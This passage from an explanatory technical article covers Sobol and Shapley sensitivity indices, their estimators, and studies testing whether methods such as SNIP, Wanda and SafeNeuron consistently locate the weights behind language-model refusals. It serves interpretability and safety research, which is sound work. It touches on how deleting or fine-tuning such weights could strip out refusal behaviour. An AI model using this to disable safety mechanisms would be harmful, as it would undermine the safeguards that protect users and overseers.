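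With the same normal distribution, the redundant pair has first-order indices of 1/3 and total indices of 2/3, so the two pairs no longer look alike. Their indices agree on [0, 1] only because that range is symmetric around ½. (Swapping a for 1 − a and b for 1 − b turns one function into an upside-down copy of the other.)

A trained network has no natural range over which to vary its weights. Varying each weight between zero and its trained value resembles removing it, while a range based on how far weights move in fine-tuning resembles later training. Narrowing the range around the trained values can also change the scores. If all of a language model's weights vary at once over a range as wide as zero to their trained values, most of the sampled networks will probably be unable to write coherent text, and the variance will mostly reflect differences among broken models.

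A researcher can make the weights vary independently in an experiment by drawing each one separately. But fine-tuning moves many weights together, so variation meant to imitate it won't be independent. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that without independence the decomposition is no longer unique, so a Sobol index no longer measures the percentage of variance that a factor explains.

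Shapley effects are one alternative. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) describes how they also divide contributions that arise from correlation. A factor's Shapley effect is the rise in explained variance when that factor is added to those already included, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. In either toy pair, a weight contributes 3/7 when added first and 4/7 when added second, so its Shapley effect is ½. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) points out that when factors are independent, the Shapley effect equals the first-order index plus an equal share of the interactions.

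Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1, even for dependent factors, but they can be misleading. Suppose f depends only on a, but b always moves in step with a. Whichever factor is added first explains all the variance, and the other adds nothing, so b gets a Shapley effect of ½ even though it doesn't appear in f. In the same way, a weight with no role in refusal could get a high score if fine-tuning tends to change it together with a weight that does affect refusal.

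### Pick-freeze sampling and Jansen's estimator

In a real network nobody can calculate the variances by hand, so researchers estimate them from random samples. The direct method uses nested averages: fix a factor at one of N values, run the model N times to get the average, and repeat for the other values. *Saltelli Algorithm*, a teaching note from North Carolina State University, puts the cost at N² runs for each index, or a million for N = 1,000. Pick-freeze sampling is much cheaper:

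1. Draw N random settings of all d factors and write them as the rows of a table, A. Draw another N settings for a second table, B.
2. For each factor i, make a copy of A and replace column i with column i of B. This gives d hybrid tables.
3. Run the network with every row of A, B and the hybrid tables, which takes N(d + 2) evaluations.
4. Compare the outputs row by row.

A row of A and the matching row of hybrid i differ only in factor i, so any difference in output is due to i, alone or through interactions. Jansen's estimator of the total index averages the squared differences:

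Tᵢ ≈ [1/(2N)] Σ (output from A − output from hybrid i)² / Var(f).

It divides by 2 because two independent draws of the same quantity differ, on average, by a squared distance of twice the variance.

For example, a row of A might have a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and the same row of B might have a = 0.9. The redundant pair's output is 0.68 with the original a and 0.96 with the new one, so half the squared difference is 0.039. In general, replacing a with a′ changes the output by (a′ − a)(1 − b). The average of (a′ − a)² is 1/6 and the average of (1 − b)² is 1/3, so half the squared difference averages 1/36. Dividing by the output variance, 7/144, gives the expected 4/7.

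The same runs also give the first-order index. A row of B and the matching row of hybrid i share only factor i, so any covariance between their outputs must come from that factor, and it equals Vᵢ.

Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators of the total index on randomly generated test functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's estimator was among the three most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for approximating the true index values. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) notes that Jansen's estimate is never negative and is exactly zero if the true index is zero. It is zero in that case because both runs in every pair give the same output when a factor has no effect. This property is useful for networks with many irrelevant weights.

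That property requires a repeatable output. If a language model samples its answers at random, two runs can differ even though the swapped weight did nothing, and Jansen's formula includes that noise in the weight's importance score. Using the probability of a fixed refusal as the output avoids this, but ties the score to one wording.

Small first-order indices are harder to estimate. At most ten factors can have an index of 0.1 or more, so nearly every weight in a large network has an index below 0.1. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator by Owen that is particularly effective in this range. It uses four sets of inputs instead of two and is unbiased, whereas the classical covariance estimator has a bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

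### Estimating indices from existing runs

Pick-freeze requires control over the factors, since the same value has to appear in two different runs. Given-data estimation works with any collection of random runs. To score factor i, sort the runs by the value of i and divide them into bins. Within a narrow bin, i barely changes, so the variance that remains must come from the other factors. If bin k contains a share Pₖ of the runs and the outputs in it have variance sₖ², then

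Sᵢ ≈ 1 − (Σₖ Pₖ sₖ²) / Var(f).

The analyst sorts the same runs again for each additional factor, so adding factors requires no new evaluations. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes a related rank-based estimator that also gets every first-order index from one sample.

Wide bins give estimates that are too low because the factor still varies inside them, but narrower bins contain fewer runs, which makes their variances noisier. With a very large sample from the redundant pair, two equal bins would give 0.32 for each weight and ten would give 0.424, compared with a true value of 0.429. Portone and colleagues found that estimates from the usual choice, bins with equal numbers of runs, can still be substantially wrong even with 100,000 runs. For normally distributed inputs, this choice makes the outermost bins very wide. Bins of equal width did better in their example, where the output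 changed fastest in those outer regions.

Unlike Jansen's estimator, given-data estimation doesn't give exactly zero to a factor that has no effect. The errors are small but can add up. Portone and colleagues tested this on a function with 1,000 inputs whose true first-order indices sum to 0.35, with the rest of the variance coming from interactions.

| Number of runs | Sum of all positive estimates | Sum of estimates above the noise cut-off |
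|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.37 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With 1,000 runs, the positive estimates add up to more than four times the total variance. To correct for this, the team applies the cut-off shown in the last column. A true index can't be negative, so negative estimates must come from error. The team mirrors them around zero, calculates the standard deviation of the result, and keeps only indices more than four standard deviations above zero. This removes the false positives but also many small, real effects. With 10,000 runs, the indices above the cut-off add up to less than half of the true sum.

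### Variance-based scores for network weights

Researchers used variance to prune neural networks years before they looked for safety weights. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a 2006 method by Lauret and colleagues that varies each weight within a fixed interval at its own frequency. If the output also oscillates at that frequency or its multiples, the weight matters. The method removes neurons whose weights contribute less than 5% of the output variance. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of weights.

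Fock, Mara and colleagues (2012), in *Black box modelling of HVAC system*, applied this kind of analysis to networks that predict the performance of an air conditioner. They estimated the total index of each of 20 hidden neurons, and for one of the three quantities they predicted, only five neurons stood out. Reducing the hidden layer from 20 neurons to five cuts the number of parameters from 101 to 26. They report the same accuracy with the smaller network, although the error for another quantity, total cooling capacity, rose by about 30%. Because they trained the smaller networks from scratch, their result shows that five neurons are enough for the task, but not whether the other 15 contributed to the original network.

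*An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) describes a pruning method by Engelbrecht that tests whether the variance of a weight's sensitivity differs from zero. The method does not compute a Sobol index, because it tests how much a local score varies instead of dividing up the variance of the output.

Portone and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories studied the largest networks in this line of work. They work on analog chips, which store each weight as an electrical conductance and use much less energy than digital chips. Setting a conductance is imprecise, and greater precision takes more energy, so they wanted to know which weights most need it. They therefore used each weight's programming error as its range.

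Their first network detects bright spots in small satellite images and has 10,696 weights. The output was the average predicted brightness over 5,000 test images. They simulated 50,000 chips and found 209 weights with first-order indices above the noise cut-off. The ten largest indices summed to 0.52, so about half the variance seems to come from roughly one weight in a thousand. Eight of those ten weights were in the first layer.

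The other 10,487 weights may also matter. The cut-off was 0.00065, about seven times the index each weight would have if all the weights shared the variance equally, so thousands of small effects could lie below it. The 209 indices above the cut-off summed to 0.96, but this total is also uncertain. Lowering the cut-off slightly, to three standard deviations, raised it to 1.14, and true first-order indices cannot sum to more than 1. Portone and colleagues have not yet checked how much the variation falls when the 209 weights are programmed more precisely.

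They would have preferred total indices, which include interactions, but could not estimate them. The pick-freeze method requires changing one conductance while keeping the rest exactly the same. This is impossible on the chip or in the simulator, because both set conductances to random values near their targets. Given-data estimators for total indices exist but need far more samples. A first-order index is never larger than the total index, so a high one shows that a weight matters, but a weight with a low one could still matter through interactions.

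This limitation mattered more in their second network, an image classifier with 174,128 weights. Programming errors reduced its accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. After 750,000 runs, 1,205 weights passed the cut-off, but their indices summed to only 0.28. Portone and colleagues think that interactions probably account for much of the rest. Small individual effects below the cut-off could also account for some of it, and first-order estimates alone can't distinguish the two.

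### From small networks to language models

A researcher can set any weight in a language model to any value, so pick-freeze is possible in principle, but it requires N(d + 2) evaluations, each a run through the whole scoring dataset. With N = 1,000 and seven billion weights, that is about 7 trillion evaluations, compared with about 7 billion for removing the weights one at a time. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used up to 65,536 sample points to analyze the eight inputs of a tiny network. They call the Sobol method practically impossible for larger image models.

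Given-data estimation doesn't require a set number of runs per weight, but the indices become smaller as the number of weights grows, so detecting them takes more runs. Seven billion first-order indices can sum to at most 1, so they average at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise cut-off is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Based on the satellite network's cut-off, it would take more than 200 billion runs to lower the cut-off to that average. There would also be more false positives. If the noise followed a normal distribution, about one irrelevant weight in 32,000 would pass a cut-off of four standard deviations. That works out to less than one false positive in the satellite network and about 220,000 in a model with seven billion weights.

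Fitting a surrogate, a simple function that approximates the model, and calculating the indices from it also reduces the number of evaluations needed. Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, used a surrogate to study training settings because each evaluation required training a network. Surrogates suit problems with few factors. For one common type, Panin proves that the squared error of the indices shrinks at least as fast as (n/ln n)^(−p/d), where n is the number of runs, p measures how smooth the function is, and d is the number of factors. With 64 factors and p = 2, halving this bound requires over four billion times as many runs.

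Scoring groups of parameters is more practical. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, so treating each block and each MLP as one factor gives 64 groups. With N = 1,000, the number of evaluations falls to 66,000. If the scoring dataset has 128 prompts, that is about 8.4 million prompt runs, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible.

These groups contain about 100 million weights on average, so a high index doesn't show where in the group the effect is located. It could come from a handful of the weights or from all of them together.

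Grouping also hides interactions between the members of a group. If the two weights of either toy pair form one group and nothing else varies, the group's first-order and total indices are both 1. They give no sign of the interaction between the weights, even though it supplies a seventh of the variance and the weights' separate first-order indices sum to only 6/7. *Randomized pick-freeze for sparse Sobol indices estimation in high dimension* (2014) shows that a group's index equals the sum of its members' indices when the factors' effects add up. If an MLP is scored as one group, it could therefore contain both a safety mechanism and its backup without the scores showing that the two interact.

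A group's score also depends on how its weights vary. Drawing each weight separately lets each one affect the output in its own way. Multiplying the whole group by one random number is simpler, but opposite effects can cancel. For example, if f = a − b and both trained values are 1, f stays at zero for any shared multiplier, so the group's score is zero even though both weights affect the output.

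No published study appears to have computed Sobol indices for safety behavior over a language model's weights, even with the weights grouped. The closest work, *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026), applies Sobol-style indices to the activations of language-model components on tasks such as recalling facts. Work on safety relies on local scores instead.

One of those local scores, the Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of Qi and colleagues, is still closely related to the Sobol indices. It multiplies the slope of the safety measure by a standard deviation. If safety were a linear function of the weights, and each weight varied independently with that standard deviation, then squaring every ESI score and dividing by the sum of the squares would give the Sobol indices exactly. First-order and total indices would be equal, because a linear function has no interactions. Both toy pairs violate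 the linearity condition because they include the product ab.

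## When local and global scores disagree

Local and global scores agree when the slope of the output stays roughly constant as the weights vary. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved a precise version of this for factors that vary independently. If the size of the slope for factor i always lies between c and C, its total Sobol index satisfies

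σ²c² / Var(f) ≤ Tᵢ ≤ σ²C² / Var(f),

where σ² is the factor's variance. When c and C are close together, the slope at the trained weights is enough to estimate the index.

In the serial pair f = ab, the slope for a is b. If each weight varies by up to 10% around its trained value of 1, this slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so the total index of a must lie between 0.40 and 0.60. Using the trained slope of 1 gives an estimate of 0.499, and the true value is 0.501. If the weights vary from 0 to 1 instead, the limits widen to 0 and 1.71, which doesn't narrow the range because an index always lies between 0 and 1.

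Local and global scores usually agree over a small range, since a smooth function is almost straight over a short distance. Dakota's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a software guide from Sandia National Laboratories, cautions that a slope may mislead if the response is highly nonlinear. But small changes to each weight can add up to a large change in the network. If d weights each move independently by about σ, the network moves a distance of about σ√d, and for seven billion weights √d is about 84,000. In Portone and colleagues' image classifier, typical errors of 2.5% of the maximum conductance caused the large fall in accuracy because all the weights had errors at once.

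The scores also need comparable scaling. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of sensitivity analysis gives the example of measuring a distance in kilometers instead of meters, which changes the slope by a factor of 1,000 and can reverse a ranking. Weights have no units, but rescaling them can have a similar effect. In the serial pair, a = 10 and b = 0.1 give the same output as a = b = 1, but the slope is now 0.1 for a and 10 for b, so b's diagonal Fisher entry is 10,000 times as large as a's. Weight times slope is still 1 for both. The Sobol indices don't change either, provided each weight varies between zero and its trained value. A slope must therefore be multiplied by a distance before it can be compared with a global score, as in the SNIP and ESI scores.

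### The toy functions near their trained values

The redundant pair is an exception to the rule about small ranges. Its output, a + b − ab, equals 1 − (a − 1)(b − 1). If b varies evenly around 1, the product averages zero for every value of a, so neither weight alone affects the average output, however narrow the range.

| Each weight uniform on [0.9, 1.1] | Redundant pair | Serial pair |
|---|---|---|
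| Slope for each weight at a = b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First-order index of each weight | 0 | 0.499 |
| Total index of each weight | 1 | 0.501 |
| Variance of output | 0.000011 | 0.0067 |
| Lowest and highest output | 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.81 and 1.21 |

Over [0, 1], both pairs had first-order indices of 3/7 and total indices of 4/7. Only the range has changed, so a Sobol index means little without the range it was computed over. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) makes this dependence explicit by treating the total index as an operator that takes a probability distribution and returns a number.

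The table also shows that a normalized index hides absolute size. Each redundant weight has the highest possible total index, but the variance of the pair's output is about 600 times smaller than the serial pair's. Indices within a single analysis are still comparable because they have the same denominator. If one network added the two outputs together, the total indices would be 0.002 for each redundant weight and 0.500 for each serial weight. Comparing indices across models, datasets or ranges requires the variances too.

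### Saturation, redundancy and changes of sign

Researchers have compared slope-based estimates with the effects of real interventions most thoroughly for activations. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the slope by the difference between the two activations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between the estimated and actual effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the actual effects. For one connection it examined closely, the effect leveled off as the activation moved from its first value to its second, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

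Saturation can cause the opposite error. An attention head scores each position in the text and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. When one position already has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights, but a large change can shift most of the weight to another position. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching missed many important components for this reason. It addresses the problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about ln(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, that change is 6.9, far outside the range where the initial slope is a good approximation.

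There is a fairly cheap way to find out whether a slope is trustworthy. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the second-order term of the Taylor expansion by the first-order estimate:

R = |½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ| / |Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ|.

Curvature changes the estimate by about a tenth when R is 0.1, but when R is close to 1 it can change the estimate's size substantially or reverse its sign. Calculating R takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. The calculation must use the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. On Llama-3.1-8B, recalculating slope and curvature at five points along the path reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang tested only activations, but the formula also applies to weights.

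Redundancy is harder to detect with this test. The test detects it when both redundant weights are set to zero together, because the slope estimate is zero but the curvature term is not. If only one weight is set to zero, both terms are zero and the test misses the redundancy.

A global score can mislead when a weight's effect changes sign. Suppose the strength of refusal is f = ½ + a(b − ½), so that b determines whether a pushes toward refusal or compliance. At a = b = 1, the model refuses fully, the slope for a is ½, and removing a halves the strength of refusal. Over [0, 1], however, a raises refusal half the time and lowers it half the time, so its first-order index is 0, although its total index is ¼. The local score correctly predicts the effect of removing a, while relying on first-order indices would lead someone to discard a weight that the trained model needs.

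### A bound from averaged slopes

Averaging the squared slope over the whole range, instead of taking the slope only at the trained weights, gives the redundant pair a positive score. If νᵢ is that average and factor i is uniform on an interval of width r, then, as Sobol’ and Kucherenko proved for r = 1,

Tᵢ ≤ r²νᵢ / (π² Var(f)).

For the redundant pair on [0, 1], the slope for a is 1 − b, whose square averages 1/3. Dividing that average by π² and by the output variance, 7/144, gives an upper bound of 0.695 on the total index, which is actually 0.571. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) shows that the bound is always about 1.22 times the true index when the output is linear in the factor, as it is for each weight in both toy pairs. The paper also gives a version of the bound that weights slopes near the middle of the range more heavily and is exact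 when the output is linear in the factor. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends this weighting to other distributions.

For a normally distributed factor, the bound is σ²νᵢ / Var(f). This closely resembles the square of an ESI score, which is the slope of judged safety times a standard deviation. Squared ESI scores would give an upper bound on each weight's total index if they were averaged over randomly varied weights, instead of computed only at the trained ones, and then divided by the variance of judged safety. The standard deviation in the score would have to be the one used to vary the weights.

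Kucherenko and Iooss note that reverse-mode differentiation, the method behind a network's backward pass, computes every slope with at most four to six times the computation of one evaluation, however many factors there are. With 1,000 random settings of the weights, a 7-billion-weight model would need 1,000 forward and backward passes through the scoring dataset, whereas pick-freeze sampling would need 7 trillion evaluations. This makes global scoring of single weights computationally feasible, but sampling the weights from wide ranges would still produce mostly broken models.

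*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) recommends the bound for screening that needs little computation. It suits this use best because a small average squared slope guarantees a small total index. However, a factor with a large average squared slope doesn't necessarily have a large total index. Sobol' and Kucherenko constructed a four-factor function whose first two factors both have a total index of 0.289. The bound is 0.354 for the first and 0.938 for the second, because the output changes very steeply with the second factor in a small part of its range. By average squared slope, the second factor appears more important than the other three combined. A safety-critical set comes from the top of the ranking, where the bound is least reliable.

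### Swapping activations instead of removing them

Guo and colleagues compared a Sobol-style score with standard importance scores in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scored activations rather than weights, and they tested factual recall rather than safety behavior. They counted each attention block and each MLP as one component, which makes 24 in GPT-2 small. The output they measured was the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one.

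They used 500 pairs of prompts, matched so that the model handled both in a broadly similar way. For each pair, they ran the first prompt but replaced one component's output at the last token with that component's output on the second prompt. The score is the average squared change in the margin, divided by twice the margin's variance across prompts, as in Jansen's estimator. Because a model's components don't vary independently, this only approximates a Sobol index.

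GPT-2 small's first MLP ranked first by this score, at 0.181, with the runner-up at 0.044. Three standard scores put it much lower:

- 11th by direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's output contributes directly to the answer
- 9th by the average fall in the margin after setting its output to zero
- 13th by the slope-based method from *AtP*

One example used a prompt about who owns Yahoo! Tech. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th.

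Part of this gap comes from squaring. The score that ranked the first MLP 9th averages signed changes, so prompts on which removal helps offset prompts on which it hurts. When Guo and colleagues squared the effects of removal, the first MLP ranked first by that score too. Squaring also gives more weight to a few large effects. The swap score reached 0.93 for one type of fact but was no higher than 0.10 for half of the 22 types.

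The replacement matters too, as the scores for two components show:

| Replacement for the component's output | First MLP | Attention in the tenth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Its output on a similar prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Its output on a prompt from another task | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Its average output | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The last two rows come from a rerun in which the similar-prompt scores were slightly lower, 0.170 and 0.038. For both components, swapping in a wrong output did more damage than zeroing the output. But on another task, working out which of two people in a sentence received something, zeroing the first MLP did more damage than swapping its output.

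Guo and colleagues tested the rankings by keeping only the top-ranked components and zeroing the rest. The intact model's accuracy was 91.2%. When two components were kept, accuracy was 70.0% with the swap ranking and 57.4% with the signed removal ranking. With four, the removal ranking was slightly ahead, at 78.0% to 75.4%, and with eight they were level. The new score therefore does not give a better ranking for every purpose, even on the task where it differs most from the others.

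### Matching a score to the expected change

A researcher who wants to know whether deleting certain weights would break refusals should delete them and measure the result. Local scores can narrow the candidates, but the final test should be to remove the whole set at once, since removing either redundant weight alone has no effect. A Sobol index over [0, 1] averages over partial removals of both weights, so it can't directly replace this test.

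Storing a model at lower precision, by contrast, moves every weight slightly, by at most half a rounding step if each is rounded to the nearest available value. If the rounding errors are roughly independent, the Sobol assumptions fit well, and the slope times the typical error is a reasonable first estimate of the resulting change. For the redundant pair, the slope of zero is then a better guide than the total index of 1, because errors of up to 10% leave refusal between 0.99 and 1.01.

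Portone and colleagues give the best example of fitting the range to the change, using ranges based on programming errors. In their satellite network, the size of the error depended on the value being stored, so two weights with equal slopes could have different indices. In the image classifier, 768 of the 1,205 weights that stood out were in one early layer. They expect the same weights to matter for other hardware errors, such as drift over time, but have not tested this.

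Fine-tuning moves many weights together, so neither independent noise nor removal represents it well. Recording how far each weight moves, and which weights move together, over several ordinary fine-tuning runs would give a better range. ESI does not account for these joint movements.

The length of fine-tuning also matters. If fine-tuning lowers both weights of a toy pair by the same amount t, the redundant pair's output is 1 − t² and the serial pair's is (1 − t)².

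| Fall in each weight | Redundant pair | Serial pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A score that is accurate for a short fine-tuning run would rate the redundant weights as almost irrelevant. Over a longer run in the same direction, refusal disappears, and the slope for each redundant weight grows from 0 to 1. Recomputing the slopes during fine-tuning would reveal this change, which scores from the original model would miss.

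## Whether different safety datasets pick out the same weights

A method meets the criterion of convergent identifiability if it picks out the same weights when run on different safety datasets. Li, Su and colleagues tested published methods for this by running each one on ten safety datasets and comparing the results.

The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which here is the number of weights in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the ten sets are identical and 0 if no weight is in all of them.

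### Ten datasets, mostly from one source

For each method, one of the ten datasets was the one its inventors had used, such as AdvBench for SNIP and Wanda. The team sampled the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labeled by type and severity of harm. For NLSR, which scores weights in a LoRA update, the inventors' dataset also came from that collection. The ten datasets therefore come from at most two sources, and a method could pick out similar weights across them without doing so across ten independently written collections.

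Li, Su and colleagues kept the original cut-offs and added others for SNIP and Wanda. They also repeated the comparison after removing the utility weights from every safety set.

| Method | Prompts per dataset | Cut-off | Models | IoU of the ten sets | IoU after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 128 | Top 1% to 9% | Llama-2-Chat (7B and 13B), Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
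| Wanda | 128 | Top 1% to 9% | Same as SNIP | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | Top 1,000 or 2,000 neurons per matrix | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | Top 20% | Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | Top 20% | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to a dataset, not a universal safety mechanism. The smallest sets of weights were the least stable across datasets. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU was 0.42 for the top 9% of weights but 0.29 for the top 1%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect a small set of weights and train the rest.

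Wanda's overlap figures are higher partly for a reason unrelated to safety. Its score includes each weight's size, which is the same on every dataset, so large weights tend to rank highly whatever the text is about.

The IoU of 0.01 for NLSR should also be interpreted with care, because NLSR trains a new LoRA update on each dataset, and each update is the product of two thin matrices. Reordering the columns of one matrix and the rows of the other in the same way moves their entries to new positions but leaves the product unchanged. So two training runs could change a model identically and still have an IoU near zero.

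### The method that did not replicate

The table omits SafeLayer, which looks for a run of consecutive layers, because Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce its results. The first of its two stages compares how similar the layer outputs are for two harmless queries with how similar they are for a harmless and a harmful query. Both kinds of pair look equally similar in the early layers, but their similarity differs in the middle layers. This difference appeared at about the same depth with all ten datasets in each of the four models tested.

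The second stage locates the safety layers more precisely. It multiplies all the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant and counts how many questions the model refuses from a set of 731 that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. If a layer belongs to the safety region, strengthening it should increase refusals.

The original code for counting refusals was not available, so the team tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed closely with a human reader (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 to 0.98), but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model. On two new sets of questions, Llama-2's refusals peaked at several layers, including 16, 20, 24 and 29, whereas SafeLayer assumes a single continuous range.

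The depth at which a model starts to distinguish harmful from harmless queries seems stable across datasets, but the layers that control refusal seem to vary. The first finding is weaker evidence of where safety behavior is located, because a difference in layer outputs doesn't show that those layers cause refusals.

### How large a common core these numbers allow

An IoU of 0.29 is far above chance. Two random sets of 1% of the weights would share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%, giving an IoU of about 0.005. With ten such sets in a model with seven billion weights, there would almost certainly be no weight that appears in all ten.

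A ten-way IoU is also a strict measure, because a weight is excluded from the intersection if even one dataset misses it. If each dataset picked out a random 88% of a fixed pool of weights, any two of the sets would have an IoU of about 0.79, but the IoU of all ten would be only 0.28, as low as the lowest SNIP result.

Li, Su and colleagues do not report what share of each set is common to all ten, but their IoU values limit what that share can be. The following calculation is not in their paper. If all ten sets are the same size and c is the share common to all ten, then in units of one set's size, the intersection is c and the parts of the ten sets outside it add up to 10(1 − c).

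The union is largest if every weight outside the core appears in only one set. It is then c + 10(1 − c), which gives

J ≥ c / (10 − 9c), and so c ≤ 10J / (1 + 9J),

where J is the IoU. The union is smallest if every weight outside the core appears in nine sets, the most possible without belonging to the core. It is then c + 10(1 − c)/9, which gives

J ≤ 9c / (10 − c), and so c ≥ 10J / (9 + J).

| Method and model | IoU | Smallest possible core | Largest possible core |
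|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1%, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.29 | 31% of each set | 80% |
| SNIP, top 9%, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.42 | 45% | 88% |
| Wanda, top 1%, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.57 | 60% | 93% |
| Wanda, top 9%, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.72 | 74% | 96% |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 1% | 9% |

The limits do not apply to SafeNeuron, whose sets can differ in size, or to any method after the subtraction.

Neither extreme is likely. An IoU of 0.29 would mean a core of about 45% if each weight outside the core had a 50% chance of entering any given set, and about 65% if that chance were 20%. The IoU alone therefore doesn't show whether the sets mostly agree.

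Comparing sets in pairs can lower the upper limit on the size of the core, since a weight common to all ten sets must be common to any two of them. Two equal-sized sets with an IoU of P share a fraction 2P/(1 + P) of their weights. If the least similar pair had an IoU of 0.5, for example, the core could be at most 67% of each set, even if the ten-way IoU alone would allow a larger core.

### Why removing utility weights lowers the overlap

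A sizable core of weights shared by all ten safety sets would support the idea of a safety region only if those weights had something to do with safety. The last column of the first table gives reason to doubt that they do. Li, Su and colleagues computed one utility set per method and model and subtracted it from all ten safety sets, which lowered the IoU. Removing the same weights from every set lowers the IoU only if the core loses a larger share of its weights than the union does. The core weights were therefore more likely to be in the utility set than the weights on which the datasets disagreed.

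The IoUs before and after removing the utility weights give a minimum for how much of the core, the weights common to all the safety sets, was also important for utility. Removing weights can only shrink the union, so the share of the core that survives is at most the new IoU divided by the old one. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, that is 0.16/0.62, or 26%, so at least 74% of the neurons common to all ten safety sets were also utility neurons. The minimum is 67% to 71% in the other three models, and about 80% for NLSR on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It is lower for single weights. When Li, Su and colleagues used the top 1% for both safety and utility on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the minimum was 31% for SNIP and 46% for Wanda.

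The set left after the subtraction is also noisier. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the top 3% of attention neurons for harmful prompts overlapped by more than 90% with the top 3% for ordinary prompts. Suppose each list has 1,000 neurons and 920 are on both, leaving 80 safety neurons. A second sample of harmful prompts replaces 40 of those 80, which were near the cut-off, with 40 others that are also not on the ordinary-prompt list. The two harmful-prompt lists still share 960 neurons, so their IoU is 0.92. But the two sets of safety neurons share only 40 of their 80, so their IoU is 0.33.

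Zhang and colleagues take the high overlap as confirmation that subtraction removes neurons with general linguistic roles. That may well be right, but it also means that a small change to the long list can replace much of the short one.

The figures in the last column probably overstate the overlap that would result if someone repeated the whole procedure. A second team would choose its own ordinary instructions as well as its own harmful prompts. Weights near the utility cut-off would then drop out of some safety sets and stay in others, which reduces the intersection and enlarges the union. Li, Su and colleagues excluded this source of disagreement by holding the utility set fixed.

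### How the subject of the prompts matters

If the sets were converging, each new dataset should reduce the overlap less than the one before. Li, Su and colleagues tested this with SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after the subtraction. They began with SafeNeuron's original dataset and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples one at a time. The last sample lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, which suggested that the overlap had settled. But when they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, it lowered the IoU by 23.7%.

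Both sequences end at 0.19 because they contain the same ten sets. The first appeared to converge because it added near-duplicates. The nine samples have almost identical average meanings, as measured by text embeddings, which represent each query as a list of numbers. The original dataset differs slightly from them, and its IoU with each sample was at least 0.10 lower than the IoU between any two samples.

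Much of the core survived the change of source. Adding a set can't shrink the union, so a 23.7% fall in IoU means that at least 76.3% of the neurons common to the nine samples were also in the original dataset's set. Still, relying on a single dataset is risky, because one new source removed up to a quarter of the core even though it covered broadly similar requests.

To vary the subject more, the team built datasets that each covered one type of harm. They used five for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron, including copyright, privacy and economic crime. For every pair of datasets, they compared the similarity of the queries with the overlap of the resulting sets.

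| Method | Pairs of datasets | Correlation between similarity and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.51–0.55 |
| SNIP, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Wanda, both models | 10 | 0.74–0.77 |
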